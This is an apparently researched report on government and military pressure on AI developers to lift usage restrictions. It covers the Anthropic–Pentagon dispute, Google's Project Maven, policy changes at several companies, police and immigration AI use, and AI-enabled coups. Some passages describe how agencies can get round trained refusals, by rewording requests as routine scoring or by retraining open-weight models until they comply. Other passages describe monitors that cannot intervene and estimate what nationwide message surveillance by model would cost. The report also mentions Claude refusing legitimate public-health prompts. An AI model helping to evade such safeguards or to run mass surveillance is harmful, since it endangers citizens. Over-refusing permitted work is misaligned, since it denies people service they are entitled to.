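# State and Military Demands for AI Without Usage Restrictions

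## What usage restrictions are and how they bind a state customer

A usage restriction is a developer's limit on what a customer may do with its AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic set these limits for everyone who uses their products, including armies, intelligence services and police forces. Most are uncontroversial, such as bans on fraud and malware. The disputed ones concern things that states in particular may want to do, such as conducting mass surveillance of their own citizens or firing weapons without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025, the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on the department's use of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop two, and the US government blacklisted the company in early 2026.

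How firmly a limit binds depends a good deal on how the developer imposes it. The developer can publish it in a policy, negotiate it into a contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or run filters around the model. The developer also chooses whether to keep the model on its own servers or give the customer a copy, which affects how firmly each kind of limit binds.

A hypothetical request helps compare them. An agency has records of city residents' party registrations, donations, petition signatures and social media posts, and asks a model to rank the residents by political loyalty. In the first case, the model runs on the developer's cloud, so the agency sends and receives text over a network while the model stays on the developer's machines.

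### The published usage policy

A usage policy is a public list of forbidden uses that applies to every customer by default. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, prohibits the loyalty ranking under more than one rule. Customers may not score people on "trustworthiness or social behavior" without notice or consent. They also may not track anyone's associations, communications or online activities without that person's consent, including by analyzing previously collected data.

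Anthropic alone writes and can revise its usage policy. It has already reworded the passages on police use once, though it described the revision as a clarification that did not change what was allowed or forbidden. Its Safeguards Team looks for breaches, and the penalties range from a warning to slower service, suspension and termination. Anthropic can enforce these penalties against an agency that uses its cloud because it can stop processing the agency's requests.

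But the policy also lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. The terms that bind an army or a spy agency may therefore differ from the public policy, and outsiders may not be able to read them.

### The negotiated contract

In late 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* explained how the company decided which government agencies could receive exceptions. Anthropic considered the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The page gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use that Anthropic might allow a carefully chosen agency. Anthropic still prohibited domestic surveillance, censorship and weapons design.

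The terms for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) were looser. By January 2026, they permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts were undisputed in Anthropic's lawsuit over the blacklisting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

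That narrowing could allow the loyalty ranking. The public policy forbids the scoring itself, but a ban on mass surveillance covers the ranking only if sorting people by records the agency already holds counts as surveillance, and the agency's lawyers could argue that it does not. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) comes closer to forbidding the ranking, because it lists "social credit" systems as an example of the high-stakes automated decisions the company will not support. But an agency could reply that the decision is not automated, since an official reads the ranking before anyone acts on it.

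A signed contract is more durable than a policy page because neither side can change it alone, though a state can still refuse to sign the next one without different terms. A contract also doesn't reveal breaches, so the parties must detect them by other means. The public is even less able to do so. When OpenAI announced that its Pentagon contract protected its limits, The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof.

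If the developer learns of a breach, it can end the contract or go to court. OpenAI mentions only termination, and says it does not expect to need it. Sometimes another company stands between the developer and the state. Anthropic's models reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and it was those partners that agreed to the usage policy.

### Refusals trained into the model

A refusal is a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests, whatever the contract says. The developer's training stores this tendency in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. OpenAI publishes its target for this behaviour as the Model Spec, and the October 2025 version lists "persecution or mass surveillance" among the harms its models should never facilitate (OpenAI, 2025). A model that met this target would presumably decline to rank a city's residents by loyalty.

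Actual models are much less dependable than that. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help in shifting power. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which somebody else lost power and the user gained nothing, and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from somebody else. An automated judge counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained nothing of substance that advanced the request.

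For power grabs, the refusal rate rose with the size of the losing party, from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a society. That trend is somewhat reassuring, but nearly six in ten requests to take power from a whole society still got at least some help. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a customer that can choose its supplier can choose one whose model rarely refuses.

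These rates do not carry over directly to the loyalty ranking. The test requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods, so models might refuse an explicit request for a loyalty list more often. But Martorell and colleagues recorded only the first answer, and an agency can ask again or reword the request. An instruction to rank people by loyalty sounds sinister, but an instruction to score each record from 0 to 100 using the weights in an attached table looks like routine office work, and a model that receives only the second instruction has little sign of the purpose.

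The same weakness also leads models to refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. According to the district court, Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Trained refusals therefore bind even a state customer with a good reason to ask, but the developer can loosen them when it accepts that reason.

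OpenAI objects in principle to pushing this layer very far. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The layer also has a practical gap, because a refusal alerts only the person who typed the request unless the developer is monitoring the traffic.

### The safety stack

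A developer monitors use through the safety stack, which consists of the filters, classifiers and monitoring tools it runs around a model. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a prompt or an answer is to fall into a forbidden category. Unlike a refusal, monitoring can cover many requests together. For example, if forty thousand near-identical prompts each attach a score to a named resident, monitoring can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single prompt. A developer that runs the stack can adjust it without retraining the model, review what it flags, and block answers while the job is still under way.

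How well a usage restriction binds a state customer depends on who runs the model. OpenAI made this point central to its defence of the Pentagon agreement. The models stay in the cloud, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits, and it criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies.

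Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon gives it less oversight than it has over commercial use. On the commercial version of Claude, safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the district court found that Anthropic cannot read the scores and that the monitor cannot intervene. A request to rank people by loyalty might receive a very high score without Anthropic learning of it.

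OpenAI's access is also limited. In its principles for national security partnerships, which it applies to its existing Pentagon work, OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wants government oversight officials to monitor high-risk deployments, with audit logs and misuse classifiers to help them where the risk warrants it. This offers little reassurance if those officials answer to the people who ordered the ranking.

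A safety stack also can't track how an answer is used after it leaves the server. The same principles commit OpenAI not to support inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them, or retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. The inference happens on OpenAI's machines, but the dismissals or arrests that follow happen elsewhere, perhaps months later, and the developer's only record is a spreadsheet of scores.

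### When the agency has the model

Claude Gov is the best-documented case of a model running on computers that its developer does not run, although Anthropic has never published its parameters. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. It cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The district court described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported that the company had told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

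Anthropic had a strong reason to prove this, because Pentagon officials had justified blacklisting the company partly by saying they feared it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence that refuted this fear also showed that Anthropic could not stop a forbidden use.

Some restraint survives the handover because a deployed Claude model is static and keeps whatever refusals it arrived with. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. An improved version requires a whole new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The developer can therefore withhold the next model, but this remedy is slow because the old copy keeps working and the agency can finish its ranking in the meantime.

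The developer of an open-weight model loses even this control, because it has published the model's parameters and anyone can run or retrain the model without further consent. The agency downloads the model and runs it on the residents' records. A licence may forbid this use, and the developer might sue, but it would first have to learn about the ranking, and the agency's prompts never reach its servers. It also has no account to suspend. The agency decides whether to run any safety stack. If the model refuses, the agency's engineers can retrain it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The developer can remove the forbidden subject from its next release or tighten its licence, but neither step affects the copy the agency already has.

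States still have legitimate reasons to want to possess a model, so that nobody else can switch it off. A supplier that can see and stop an agency's attempt to rank people by loyalty can also see and stop a lawful operation on which lives depend. An outage or a change of policy at the supplier can also interrupt the agency's work.

### Power concentration

The case for letting an outsider refuse a state rests largely on the danger of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over a society and courts, legislatures, voters and officials can no longer check that group's power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme form, in which AI enables a few people to acquire power, disempower a majority with it, and entrench the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They observe that heads of state have always relied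 on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and on ordinary people's labour, military service and cooperation. AI could replace some of the people in both groups. Traditional coups needed many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that a small group with highly advanced systems could carry one out, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes people already in office among those who might try, in a "self-coup". The loyalty ranking likewise takes many clerks and informers when done by hand, and some of them will stall, leak the list or warn a neighbour. With a capable model, a handful of officials can do it in private. A usage restriction that holds would restore some of the resistance those clerks used to provide, and it would matter most where a state turns AI on its own population.

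This argument is about what could happen, and one problem with it is that it leaves a check on government with a company that nobody elected. OpenAI acknowledges that government AI can "concentrate state power", but holds that accountable democratic institutions should set the limits, not "a small group of private actors". Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made the point more bluntly in February 2026, when he told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon had other suppliers to choose from, who "would never hold any veto power over" it.

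Can a private supplier keep a usage restriction that a state wants removed? The government can switch suppliers, insist on new terms, demand a copy of the model, or punish the company for refusing. The developer can rely on its contract and any limits it trained into the model, and it can cut off access if the model runs on its own cloud.

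## How AI companies dropped their own bans on military work, 2018–2025

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened their usage restrictions on military and intelligence work. The Pentagon did not demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions until autumn 2025. Google's case goes back furthest. In 2018, its staff forced it out of a military project, and it then publicly promised not to build AI for weapons.

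### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts interpret images from its 1,100 drones. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use machine learning to identify what the images showed and improve the targeting of strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it by working through another company, ECS Federal. News of the contract spread among Google's employees in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March.

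*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter by early April. Gizmodo (2018) reported that by mid-May nearly 4,000 had signed and about a dozen employees had resigned, and called these the first known mass resignations over a Google business decision. Firstpost later reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations.

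Besides an end to Maven, the signatories asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, for a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology", as Fortune (2018) reported. According to Engadget's *Google employees petition CEO to drop out of Pentagon AI project*, they also argued that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon made Maven no less risky for Google, whose products reach into billions of people's lives.

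Google answered that its software only flagged images for human review and would save lives. It also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could keep using without Google's help. If so, the staff could get Google's engineers and name removed from Maven, but could not stop the military from using the technology.

Google executives said the Maven contract was worth only $9 million. Internal emails gave a figure of about $15 million and showed that Google saw the project as a way to get more military and intelligence work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). The company expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year. Quartz described a pitch for a surveillance tool with which users could click on a building to see everything associated with it, and could monitor vehicles, people and crowds across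 a whole city.

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract. She said the backlash had been bad for Google. The company kept working on Maven until March 2019, and it did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts. The Pentagon continued the project without Google, and by 2026 Maven's software came from Palantir, a data analysis company, and used Anthropic's Claude.

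### The AI Principles and their revision

The same month, Google published its AI Principles, which listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
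- anything built for ends that conflict with human rights or generally recognised international law

This was far less than the staff had asked for. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The promises might have allowed Maven, since Google maintained that the project only sorted images for people to review. Google alone decided what its promises meant, and it signed a cloud contract with the Israeli government while they were in force.

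The four pledges were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025), but were gone on 4 February. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the revision, Fortune (2025) reported. They explained it in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post about the company's annual report on the subject, without mentioning weapons or surveillance. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies now published common standards for it. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership and said they believed democracies should lead.

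Google kept its commitments from the old list to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks. In 2018, however, it had committed to weighing them only for the general category of harmful technology, and the bans on weapons and abusive surveillance had no such exception. Under the new wording, Google could go ahead with a weapons project if it judged that the project was consistent with international law and that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

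### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses a year earlier, when it rewrote its usage policy on 10 January 2024 without an announcement. The Intercept revealed the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI kept a ban on developing or using weapons, and it told The Washington Times (2024) that it still prohibited "communications surveillance" as well.

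OpenAI first said that it had wanted a clearer and more readable policy. It then told Army Technology that the old policy had left unclear whether its work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, counted as "military". That ambiguity would have justified an exception for defensive work, but OpenAI removed the whole category. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the company had replaced a clear prohibition with "flexibility and compliance with the law", and that much military activity is lawful. The old ban may have had little effect, because in 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it.

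Lazzaro (2024) reported that OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military by October 2024. On 24 October the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) responded the same day by explaining how it chose national security work. Its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use. It gave mild examples, such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm.

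Anthropic loosened its restrictions through contracts. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions for selected government agencies in June 2024. These let intelligence analysts use Claude to identify sabotage campaigns, for example, or to give early warning of military action. In November 2024 Anthropic formed a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, and in June 2025 it announced Claude Gov. Anthropic, which later refused the Pentagon's terms, says it was the first developer of leading models to deploy them on classified US networks, according to AI Spectrum India.

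Meta allowed military use of its open-weight Llama models without changing its written ban. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids military use and espionage, but on 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence and national security agencies and the contractors supporting them could use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) names fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Another partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

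The licence for Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025, still bans military use, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences. Government agencies can apply to Meta for permission to do something the policy forbids, and Meta decides case by case, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. In September 2025, Meta announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) that it was extending its offer of Llama to allied governments.

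Three days before Clegg's announcement, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Another Chinese paper described using Llama to help police process large amounts of data. Meta said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it cannot see what people do with a model after they download it. Its ban probably deterred American contractors, which Meta could sue, more than it deterred the Chinese army. Gizmodo treated Clegg's announcement as a response to the embarrassment. Pomfret and Pang's report may well explain the timing, but Meta can hardly have recruited fourteen partners, some of them already using Llama, in three days.

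The wording changed as follows:

| Developer and date | Earlier wording | Later wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Bans "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Bans using the service to "harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" | The Intercept |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One general usage policy, with no published government exceptions | Selected agencies may carry out "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" | Anthropic |
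| Meta, November 2024 | Bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same ban, but Llama is open to US agencies "working on defense and national security applications" | Meta and Clegg |
| Google, February 2025 | Bans weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Google assesses whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" | Google, 2018 and Google, 2025 |

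In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That maximum was about thirteen times the value of the Maven contract that had set off the employee protests at Google.

### Why the companies moved

There is little evidence of direct state pressure in this period. As far as outsiders can tell, all four companies changed their policies before the government demanded it. When OpenAI deleted its ban, the Pentagon was still exploring how it could use language models. Two months earlier Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, had said that most of the systems on offer were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles. The White House memorandum of October 2024 encouraged national security uses of AI but also set limits on them. Google's revision is harder to judge because it came fifteen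 days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, and the company may have wanted to please the new administration. Still, there is no public sign that an official asked for it.

Commercial interest is a much better supported explanation. OpenAI cited the DARPA work as a reason for its change, and it was pitching to the military within the year. For Google, even the full $200 million would have added less than 0.1 per cent to the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which was about $350 billion in 2024. But Google had valued Maven for the larger contracts that might follow, and it could have valued the 2025 contract for the same reason.

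Competition could explain the timing of Google's decision, since it revised its principles only after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to national security customers. It explains less about OpenAI, which went first, although its main investor, Microsoft, was already a major defence contractor. The competitive pressure grew as more companies signed up. In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, observed that Google could point to rivals that had accepted similar terms. Google's staff had rejected much the same argument in 2018.

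In their statements, the companies put more weight on China and on the need for democracies to stay ahead. Clegg argued that a global standard for open models would emerge with or without the United States, and that it should not be a Chinese one. OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that democracies "should continue to take the lead in AI development", and Google used almost the same sentence four months later. Executives may well have believed this. But in January 2024 OpenAI cited clarity and DARPA to explain its change, and it made the argument about democracies nine months after dropping the ban. Rivalry with China is also a better reason for helping an army than for dropping a promise against surveillance that violates international norms.

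Google could change course so easily partly because its employees had lost leverage. It had wanted military work in 2018 too, but employees then were able to pressure it into giving the work up. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' position, and that Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest. The open letter against the 2026 agreement had drawn around a thousand signatures by early May, according to a researcher at Google DeepMind, but the company stood by the deal.

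## Police and immigration agencies, and why domestic uses matter most

In June 2024, Anthropic began granting government agencies exceptions to its usage restrictions for foreign intelligence work, but it kept its ban on domestic surveillance. In September 2025, shortly before the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions, that ban caused a dispute over civilian agencies, namely the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Secret Service protects the president and investigates financial crime, and ICE arrests and deports immigrants.

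### The dispute of September 2025

*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that private contractors working for federal law enforcement asked Anthropic to let them use Claude for tasks its policy forbade, including surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic refused. Its sources were two senior Trump administration officials who spoke anonymously. The article names neither the contractors nor their projects, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public knows about the refusals mainly from people who objected to them.

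The contractors had few good substitutes. In some cases, the officials said, Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. Anthropic had also agreed to offer its services to government agencies for $1, but an agency that accepted could be unable to use Claude for a central part of its job.

The officials complained that the terms were vague and worried that Anthropic enforced them selectively, according to its politics. One of them said the company was passing moral judgement on how law enforcement agencies do their work. The charge of political bias is the weakest, because the position had been in effect for a long time, according to Albergotti. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because Anthropic's policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. The policy did list some specific acts, which Gizmodo quoted at the time, such as tracking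 a person's location, emotional state or communications "without their consent". But suspects rarely consent to being tracked, so read literally, this rules out much ordinary detective work.

OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to allow lawful monitoring. On that reading, police with legal authority could use OpenAI's models to watch a suspect, while Anthropic's wording would still require the suspect's consent.

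Albergotti also compared AI with ordinary office software. An agency that buys Microsoft Office can use Excel to track weapons or pencils, and Microsoft has no say. The comparison fairly describes what government buyers are used to. It is less convincing as an argument that AI should follow the same rule, because AI can read intercepted messages itself, while a person still has to read the ones stored in a spreadsheet.

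### What the agencies use language models for

ICE already uses language models to read some of its material. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has to publish an inventory of its AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found more than 200 active uses in the January 2026 inventory, nearly 37% more than the previous July. ICE had added 25, three of them from Palantir.

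One Palantir tool uses a language model to write a short summary of each tip the public submits online, which helps staff find urgent ones sooner, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the system works on tips in any language. Another tool, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), helps the officers who carry out deportations. It uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants.

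DHS decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label that would have required extra risk controls. It reasoned that the tool produces only addresses and is not the principal basis for any decision that significantly affects someone. DHS says officers review and validate the output before they decide what to do. This reasoning is plausible for address extraction alone, but officers need an address before they can arrest someone at home, so the tool saves labour on enforcement even if a human makes every decision. DHS classified 46 of its AI uses this way, as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Varoon Mathur, a former White House adviser on AI, told FedScoop this was "jarring to see".

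Outside checks on ELITE have been weak. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the tool, and that ICE let new recruits use it before they had passed background checks.

The FBI's use of AI has also grown quickly. Its public inventory listed 19 uses in 2024 and 50 in 2025, 27 of them for law enforcement, and FedScoop (2026) noted that none of the high-impact uses already in operation had completed the required risk steps. By August 2026 the bureau had approved 139 uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). These totals include facial recognition and other systems that are not language models. In September Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said the bureau's AI use had grown 605% since he took over. Ferreira (2026),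 in *Kash Patel says that AI use at the FBI has 'increased by 605%'*, called that figure seemingly unsupported but possibly grounded in truth.

Patel gave a fuller description in *Kash Patel Uncovers Secret FBI Documents* in May 2026. When someone phones the FBI's national tip centre, AI tools transcribe the call, draft a summary and compare it with other open tips. They also score each tip so that examiners see the most threatening first. Patel credited this process with stopping a planned mass shooting at a North Carolina preschool. Other tools translate foreign messages with roughly 80% accuracy, and linguists handle the rest.

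Much less is public about the Secret Service. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed one AI use for it in January 2025, compared with 27 for ICE.

It is hard to tell which suppliers' restrictions cover this work. ICE uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés, but for ELITE and the tip line, DHS names Palantir as the vendor and describes the underlying models only as commercially available. If Anthropic supplied a model, extracting the home address of someone ICE wants to arrest might well count as tracking that person's location under its restrictions. If OpenAI supplied it, the question would be whether the monitoring was authorised. If the model were open-weight, its developer could not see the work at all. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reported Patel's remark that "every major tech company" is embedded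 in the FBI, but the remark does not show what terms those companies set.

### Why repression has needed many people

A government that wants to repress its own population has to watch people, decide which of them are threats, and use force against those people. This has required a large staff, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that existing autocracies can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that autocracies with powerful AI would not have this limit.

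Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They argue that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need human support for a coup. They think this could happen even in an established democracy. Leaders with such systems would avoid the kind of refusal that plotters met in Moscow in August 1991, when members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament and the attempted coup collapsed within days.

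This is why it matters so much whom the AI replaces. An FBI examiner who reads reports about American citizens, or an ICE employee who looks up addresses, can help protect Americans from their own government by refusing to do the work. If software does their part, an official who wants to misuse the agency has fewer people to persuade. A model that translates a foreign army's radio traffic may also put linguists out of work, but their refusal to translate would not have given Americans that protection.

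Surveillance also affects whether anyone else can resist. Strikes, protests, lawsuits and opposition campaigns start with a few people who find each other and agree to act, and are easiest to stop at that stage. Amodei worries that a powerful AI could read billions of conversations, detect disloyalty as it forms and let a government suppress it before it spreads. He thinks it might even list people who disagree with the government but have never said so. Few crowds would gather under a state that could do this, so it would rarely need to send troops against them.

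Some of this is a forecast. Nobody has shown that current models can reliably detect unspoken dissent, and human officers still make the arrests. DHS and the FBI say that people review what their tools produce, and Patel writes that the bureau is "not replacing humans". But he also told an interviewer that humans alone could never sift through all the tips the FBI receives, the Washington Examiner reported. That is a good reason to use AI on a tip line, but AI that can sift through more than humans can would also remove a practical barrier to reading everybody's messages.

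The argument therefore does not count against all police use of AI. Patel says the FBI located 6,300 missing children in 2025 and arrested 2,000 abusers, largely thanks to its new technology. Even if he overstates AI's contribution, a rule that kept language models out of all such cases would do real harm. Searching one suspect's phone under a warrant poses little danger of concentrating power. The danger grows as the agency extends the search to people it has no reason to suspect, which until recently was impractical because it meant paying people to read all the material.

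### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Patel's account of the FBI's work allows a rough estimate of how much that barrier has fallen. He writes that a single search warrant can produce 180,000 messages, which six or seven analysts working every day would need four or five weeks to review. The midpoints of those ranges give about 205 analyst-days of work, or roughly 880 messages per analyst per day.

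Suppose a government wants to check the messages of every adult in the United States, about 270 million people. Assume each adult sends or receives 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens each. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, about three-quarters of an English word. The messages come to 1,500 tokens per person a day, and instructions add 500, for a total of 2,000. For each person, the model writes a score and a brief reason, which together take 40 tokens.

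The estimate assumes a price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, which is what Anthropic charged for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, when it launched in October 2025. Competitors sold small models for less. Anthropic's policy forbids the job, so its price serves only as a benchmark. The estimate also assumes that each analyst costs $400 a day, including overheads.

The daily cost of the model is then:

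- reading: 270 million × 2,000 = 540 billion tokens, which cost $540,000
- writing: 270 million × 40 = 10.8 billion tokens, which cost $54,000

| | Language model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Readers needed | None | About 15 million |
| Cost per day | About $594,000 | About $6.1 billion |
| Cost per adult per day | About 0.2 cents | About $23 |

The model costs about $217 million a year, and the analysts cost roughly ten thousand times as much. This overstates the gap somewhat, because FBI analysts looking for evidence read more carefully than someone skimming for signs of disloyalty would. If skimming were ten times faster, the government would still need 1.5 million readers, at about a thousand times the model's cost.

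The number of readers matters more than the money. Fifteen million is about one adult in eighteen, and no government could hire that many people in secret or count on all of them to keep quiet about the work. Running the model would take only a small team of engineers.

Errors are a more serious difficulty. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of people, it would produce 2.7 million false alarms every day, far more than any police force could investigate. A more capable model, at five times the price, could recheck those people's messages for only about $30,000 more a day, though some errors would remain. An agency that has to justify its actions in court could not work this way, but a ruler who only wanted a list of people to keep out of public jobs might accept the errors.

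The estimate also leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages. Encryption and legal limits both make this harder, and which kinds of domestic surveillance are legal is a complicated question. Public posts are much easier to obtain. ICE signed a five-year, $5.7 million contract for software called Zignal Labs, which scans eight billion social media posts a day, according to Neowin's *ICE now using AI software*. That comes to around $3,100 a day. ICE is buying licences to a product that other customers also pay for, so the cost of the scanning itself can't be inferred from the price. But an agency can already buy a search of public posts on this scale for less than the daily pay of eight analysts in the estimate above.

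### Where the line between domestic and foreign use breaks down

If domestic uses are the most dangerous, a developer might restrict police and immigration agencies and give armies and foreign intelligence services more freedom. Anthropic's exceptions of June 2024 roughly followed this pattern. There are at least three reasons to doubt that this is the right division.

Governments can turn weapons built for war against their own people. Amodei imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also suppress dissent by following every citizen. Democracies normally have safeguards against using the military at home, but he points out that a government might get around these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. His main fear is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar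 also focus on soldiers, and recommend that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

This seems right, and it means the buyer's identity is a poor guide to the danger. Surveillance tools cross the same boundary. Neowin, citing the magazine Jacobin, reported that the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use Zignal Labs. A better guide is whether a system replaces people whose refusal could stop repression. Fully autonomous weapons would replace such people wherever the army first used them, which helps explain why Anthropic later held out against both these weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

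Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons still differ in urgency and in what a ban would sacrifice. Language models can already sort millions of messages, while Amodei describes drone warfare as not yet fully autonomous. Armed drones also have legitimate uses, such as the defence of Ukraine. Amodei regards domestic mass surveillance as entirely illegitimate, but for autonomous weapons he calls for caution, oversight and safeguards.

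Foreign intelligence creates a different problem, because agencies that spy on foreigners also collect the messages citizens send to those foreigners. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. FBI agents searched the resulting databases, which included Americans' messages, for information about Americans.

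An intelligence service might ask a model to identify everyone in contact with a foreign campaign group. The task looks like the intelligence analysis that Anthropic permits because the target is foreign, but the answer would include every American who wrote to the group. A second request could rank those Americans by how strongly they support the group.

A developer could address this in its usage policy by restricting what the agency does with citizens' data, however the agency obtained it. The second request would then break the rules even though the first did not. Enforcing the restriction is harder, because the model may be unable to tell which names belong to Americans, and Anthropic cannot see either request on a classified network. The distinction between domestic and foreign uses still holds in principle, but a developer that allows foreign intelligence work has to trust the agency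 to observe it.

A remaining problem is that a rule against surveillance "of Americans" does not protect the roughly 96% of the world's population who are not American. Many of them have reason to want protection. Amodei himself warns that a country with a lead in AI could use it to gain power over other countries, and that governments could use AI to repress their own populations even if no country dominated the others.

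There is a reasonable case for protecting a country's own citizens first. The US government can arrest someone in Ohio, dismiss them from a public job or stop them from voting much more easily than it can someone in Brazil. Surveillance at home also threatens the elections and courts that could restrain the government's conduct abroad. Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, which would be hard if developers prohibited all foreign surveillance.

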